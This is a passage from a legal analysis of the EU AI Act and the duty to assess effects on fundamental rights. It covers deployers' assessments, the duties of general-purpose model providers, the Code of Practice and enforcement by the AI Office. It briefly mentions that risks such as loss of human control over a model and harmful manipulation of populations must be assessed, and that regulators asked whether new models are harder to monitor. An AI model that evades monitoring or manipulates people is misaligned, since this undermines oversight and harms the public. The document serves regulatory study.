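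An explanation helps an applicant prove a case, but the loan or compensation has to come from other law, such as the ban on discrimination or the GDPR's rules on compensation. The legislators relied on this. *Recital 170* of the AI Act states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. To use them, the immigrants in the example would have to recognise that the refusal was part of a pattern, find a lawyer and sue a bank. The UNGPs' commentary lists the cost of claims and the difficulty of finding a lawyer among the common barriers to justice.

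### What happens to a deployer that ignores Article 27

The AI Act sets no EU-level fine for breaching Article 27. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists. These include the general duties of deployers in Article 26 but not Article 27.

Member states must therefore set their own penalties for skipping a FRIA, and Article 99(1) requires these to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The 2026 amending regulation strengthened this paragraph, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. It now refers to "any infringement" and expressly mentions administrative fines, which removes most of the doubt about whether a country may fine a deployer for breaching Article 27. Still, one country could impose a heavy fine for an offence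 that brings only a warning in another. Each country also decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, which will carry out many of the assessments.

The bank would risk more by ignoring what it found. If it had reason to believe that the system was putting fundamental rights at risk and kept using it, it would breach Article 26(5) and could face the EU-level fine. When authorities set the amount, they must consider anything the bank did to reduce the harm to people, which gives it some financial reason to help the rejected applicants. The bank could also face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover if it gave a supervisor misleading answers to follow-up questions about the FRIA.

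The UNGPs carry no penalties. A bank that disregards them may lose investors or customers, and may also break other laws by doing so, but nobody can fine it for failing to follow Principle 17.

### Does Article 27 go beyond due diligence, or complement it?

Article 27 arguably goes further than due diligence, even where the law requires due diligence of some companies. A due diligence law can let a company decide which of its activities to assess closely. Article 27 specifies which uses of AI need an assessment, when it must be done and what it must contain, and requires the deployer to send the results to an authority. A supervisor can therefore ask a bank for its FRIA of a particular scoring system and either receive it or learn that none exists.

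The case is weaker if it rests on what deployers must do with the assessment's results, since only Principle 19 expressly calls for prevention. Under Principle 17, companies should begin due diligence before an activity starts, although they may often have commissioned human rights assessments too late. It would therefore be wrong to treat due diligence as a reaction to past scandals and the FRIA as the first preventive tool.

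Marco Fasciglione, a legal scholar at Italy's National Research Council, takes a different view in *Governing AI Risks Across Regulatory Layers* (2026). He compares the FRIA with due diligence under the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), the EU law that binds very large companies. He regards them as complementary layers because due diligence provides a framework for the whole enterprise, while the FRIA examines the effects of one system where a deployer uses it. His case study is also credit scoring, where risks to rights arise in both the design and the deployment of a system.

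This account fits the example better. The fault lies partly in the software company's design, which the bank can describe in a FRIA but can correct only through its relationship with that company. Due diligence covers that relationship, while the FRIA requires the bank to examine a system that a survey of its whole business might have missed.

The layers complement each other only where both exist, though. Most private employers that use recruitment software do not need a FRIA, and most are also too small for the directive to apply. Fasciglione himself points to gaps in how the two regimes fit together and saw the Digital Omnibus as a chance to improve this. However, the amended Article 27(4) provides for reusing a DPIA but not the results of due diligence.

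A bank can still connect the FRIA and due diligence itself. The error rates it obtains during contract negotiations belong under element (d) of the FRIA, and its talks with immigrant associations will help it list the affected groups under element (c). After launch, it can check the risks recorded in the FRIA against its refusals and complaints, as Principle 20 recommends, and update the assessment when the two no longer match.

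## What duties bind providers of general-purpose models?

A company does not have to carry out a FRIA for developing or selling a general-purpose model. Article 27 addresses deployers of high-risk AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system. Suppose a city welfare office assesses benefit claims with a software company's tool, which uses a general-purpose model to read claimants' letters. The office must carry out a FRIA. The software company and the model's developer need not, even if the model causes harm by misreading letters.

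Other articles of the AI Act do bind them, and some of these mention fundamental rights.

| Role | Duty to examine effects on fundamental rights | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | None in Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Article 55, if the effect counts as a systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system under Annex III | Article 9, for the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2027 |
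| Deployer covered by Article 27 | The FRIA, for its own use | 2 December 2027 |

### Documentation and systemic risk

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

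None of these duties requires a provider to ask whom the model might harm. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The GDPR may also require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from a developer that trains a model on personal data, because the developer is normally the controller of that processing. Filodiritto's *Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights* points out that authorities may treat a provider with significant control over a system as a joint controller with the deployer.

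Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies that use the model. One family's wrongly refused benefit claim would not qualify, but a model's tendency to misread migrants' letters might if hundreds of public offices relied on it.

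### How the Code of Practice treats fundamental rights

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for complying with Article 55, which does not prescribe one itself. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta declined to sign, but non-signatories must still comply with Article 55 in some other way.

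Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Only the description of manipulation mentions fundamental rights. Signatories consider other effects on rights through a separate process. Each signatory lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination, but it may conclude that no further assessment is needed.

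A provider that dropped discrimination from its list of systemic risks without any analysis would find that hard to defend. Its easiest argument would be that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and older and weaker models discriminate too. But the Code itself lists "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and organisations are likely to trust a more capable model with more decisions.

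If the provider identifies a systemic risk to a right, the Code is stricter than Article 27. The provider must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, define an acceptable level of risk, and go ahead with the model only if the risk is within it. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, restrict the model or withhold it. Article 27 sets no such condition for a welfare office that has completed a FRIA. However, the provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

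The Code also covers harm after release. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the signatory must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. Samwald and colleagues mention community consultations and dialogue with affected people as ways to gather information, but signatories can choose other methods. Signatories must give the AI Office a full report on each model, while the public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

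The third draft of the code, from March 2025, gave fundamental rights less weight. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the drafters had put discrimination and privacy on an optional list, although recital 110 of the Act names both as examples of risks. It blamed a narrow reading of the link between systemic risk and advanced capabilities. In a joint letter that the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) also published, civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights for information only and did not say where an investigation should start.

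The final text of July 2025 partly addressed these objections. The draft had offered the other risks "for potential consideration", whereas signatories now commit to drawing on them when they compile their lists. But the drafters did not add discrimination or privacy to the four risks that everyone must assess, and they kept the link to advanced capabilities, which comes from the Act.

### What the deployer learns about the model

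The welfare office needs to know how often the tool misreads letters and whose letters it misreads most. Suppose one letter in eight comes from someone writing in a second language, and the model misreads 10 per cent of these letters but only 2 per cent of those from native speakers. The overall error rate is 3 per cent, which looks harmless. The office can plan for the 10 per cent rate only if somebody measures it and tells the office.

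Under Article 53(1)(b), the model's developer must give the software company documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and the type and origin of its training data, but not error rates by group. It also omits methods for detecting bias in the data, which Annex XI, the equivalent list for the AI Office, mentions. The developer may never have tested the model on anything like a benefit claim, and it is allowed to protect trade secrets.

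The software company can ask for more under Article 25(4), which requires it to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation added AI models to the supplies named in Article 25(4) and made breaches subject to the same EU-level fines as breaches of Article 26. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a software company could reach a written agreement with a developer whose model it has only downloaded. A small company that buys access from a large developer will also have little power to negotiate and may have to accept standard terms.

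The software company writes the instructions for use under Article 13. It must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so it might give the office only the 3 per cent figure. The office has no right under the Act to see the documentation that the developer gave the software company. To get group figures, it would have to insist on them in its contract or test the tool on past letters.

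If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the error rates may change even though the tool looks the same to the office's staff. The contracts should therefore require the developer to announce new versions and the software company to repeat its tests on each one.

The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A software company that gets too little documentation from its model supplier can complain there instead of risking a dispute with the supplier.

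### When the model company has another role

A model company takes on further duties if it also provides or uses a high-risk system. If it sells its own recruitment tool, for example, it is the provider, and from December 2027 Article 9 will require it to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. If it uses the tool to hire its own staff, it is also a deployer, but like most private employers it would not need a FRIA.

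Suppose instead that the company runs a school on behalf of a city and grades pupils with a system built on its own model. This is a high-risk use by a private provider of a public service, so the company must carry out a FRIA. It would send the results to the AI Office, which under the amended Article 75 supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

Most deployers that skip a FRIA face only national penalties, but the new Article 75c allows the AI Office to fine the operators it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. A model company that deploys its own system is therefore one of the few deployers that risk an EU-level fine for breaching Article 27.

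Customers can also turn a general assistant into a high-risk system. If the welfare office starts using a chatbot to score claims, Article 25(1) makes the office the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The company can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that customers must not change its chatbot into a high-risk system. It can easily add such a clause, which leaves the office with a provider's duties but no right to the company's help.

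### Should developers have to assess effects on rights?

The argument for leaving model developers out of Article 27 is that a model's effects on rights depend on where and how an organisation uses it. One office may use a model to read benefit letters, while another uses the same model to suggest recipes. The developer does not know how long the benefits office withholds payment, which officials check the model's output or whether claimants can afford a lawyer. A developer that had to assess every possible use would probably produce a long document of little use to anyone.

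The deployer cannot change the model. The developer chooses the training data and decides what the model should refuse to do, whether to release it, and in what form. Filodiritto similarly objects to the FRIA because the deployer takes no part in design and development, and says the provider and deployer therefore need to exchange information to understand the risks. In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Onitiu's *How a human rights perspective could complement the EU's AI Act* proposed a mandatory due diligence duty for providers, based on the UNGPs.

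The EU has since accepted that developers are responsible for one harm that depends on how a system is used. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned placing AI systems on the market if they can foreseeably and reproducibly generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The regulation's recitals mention cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The ban applies to systems, so it covers a model company that offers its own image generator or chatbot, but not one that only supplies the model.

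Discrimination is harder to handle in this way, because the same error can be trivial in one setting and very harmful in another. It makes sense for developers to measure how their models treat different languages and groups, and for deployers to work out how any differences affect the people they serve. A new Article 4a removes an obstacle to this testing by allowing model providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it expressly creates no obligation to do so.

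### What the UNGPs expect, and what developers publish

The UNGPs make no exception for companies whose products have many uses. Under Principle 13, these companies should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products. B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, applies this to how customers use technology. Its *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* (2023) covers rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, as well as children's rights.

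A developer that followed this approach would start its assessment before training and consult people whom the model could affect. It should look closely at the foreseeable uses that could cause the most severe harm, such as decisions on benefits, policing or asylum, but it need not examine every customer. It could use its leverage over customers by setting conditions in its contracts, offering them test results and cutting off those who cause serious harm. A developer that lets anyone download its model loses most of this leverage on release, so it has more reason to complete the assessment before then.

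Among the large developers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have public human rights policies that refer to the UNGPs. Microsoft and Meta have also published human rights reports. These documents cover whole companies with many products, so readers can learn little from them about what a company found when it assessed a particular model.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about individual models. The system cards they release with new models describe tests for dangerous capabilities and often some tests for bias. Anthropic also explained in 2023 that it had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the written principles used to train Claude. This may improve how a model behaves, but it does not show the company what happens to people when others use the model.

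### Does the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive fill the gap?

The CSDDD could have turned some of these expectations into law for model developers. The EU cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
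| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | National law |

The directive still covers the largest developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and the employee threshold does not apply to non-EU companies. Whether the directive covers OpenAI and Anthropic will depend on their EU sales by then. Mistral, a French company, would have to exceed both thresholds, and its workforce has been far below 5,000.

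Even for these companies, the directive covers little of what customers do. Due diligence extends to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". As Filodiritto explains, the downstream part of that chain consists of distributing, transporting and storing a product for the company or on its behalf. A welfare office that uses a model to read letters does none of these. The contractors who label the training data are in the upstream part, so the directive protects them better than it protects welfare claimants.

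Filodiritto nevertheless argues that the directive covers the development of AI, and that companies must show that they took appropriate measures to protect rights that its use may impair. This argument has some merit because designing and training a model are part of the developer's own operations, so a claimant could say that the harm began there. But legislators deliberately left customers' use out of the chain of activities, and a court may hesitate to bring it back in this way.

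The claimant would also have to sue under national law. The directive's 2024 text would have made companies liable for damage they caused by intentionally or negligently failing to prevent or end harm. The amended directive gives victims a right to full compensation only where national law already holds the company liable. Authorities can still fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but claimants do not receive that money.

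Companies are unlikely to close this gap voluntarily. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Companies must live up to their human rights, climate and environmental responsibilities* (2026) reports that many companies deal with human rights and environmental risks separately or not at all. The finding covers business in general, and large technology companies may do better than most.

### Enforcement since August 2026

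The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, get access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to begin with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

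The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports, after several hacking incidents involving AI models. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

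Copyright is the only subject on that list that is itself a fundamental right, since Article 17(2) of the Charter protects intellectual property. The published accounts do not mention discrimination, privacy or access to social benefits, but they may be incomplete. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, and some of those could concern effects on rights.

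Later steps also dealt with safety. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesperson warned in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

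The AI Office could ask providers about fundamental rights without new powers. The Code already requires signatories to describe in their reports how they compiled and narrowed down their lists of risks. The office could compare those descriptions and ask any provider that left discrimination off its list to show the analysis behind that decision.
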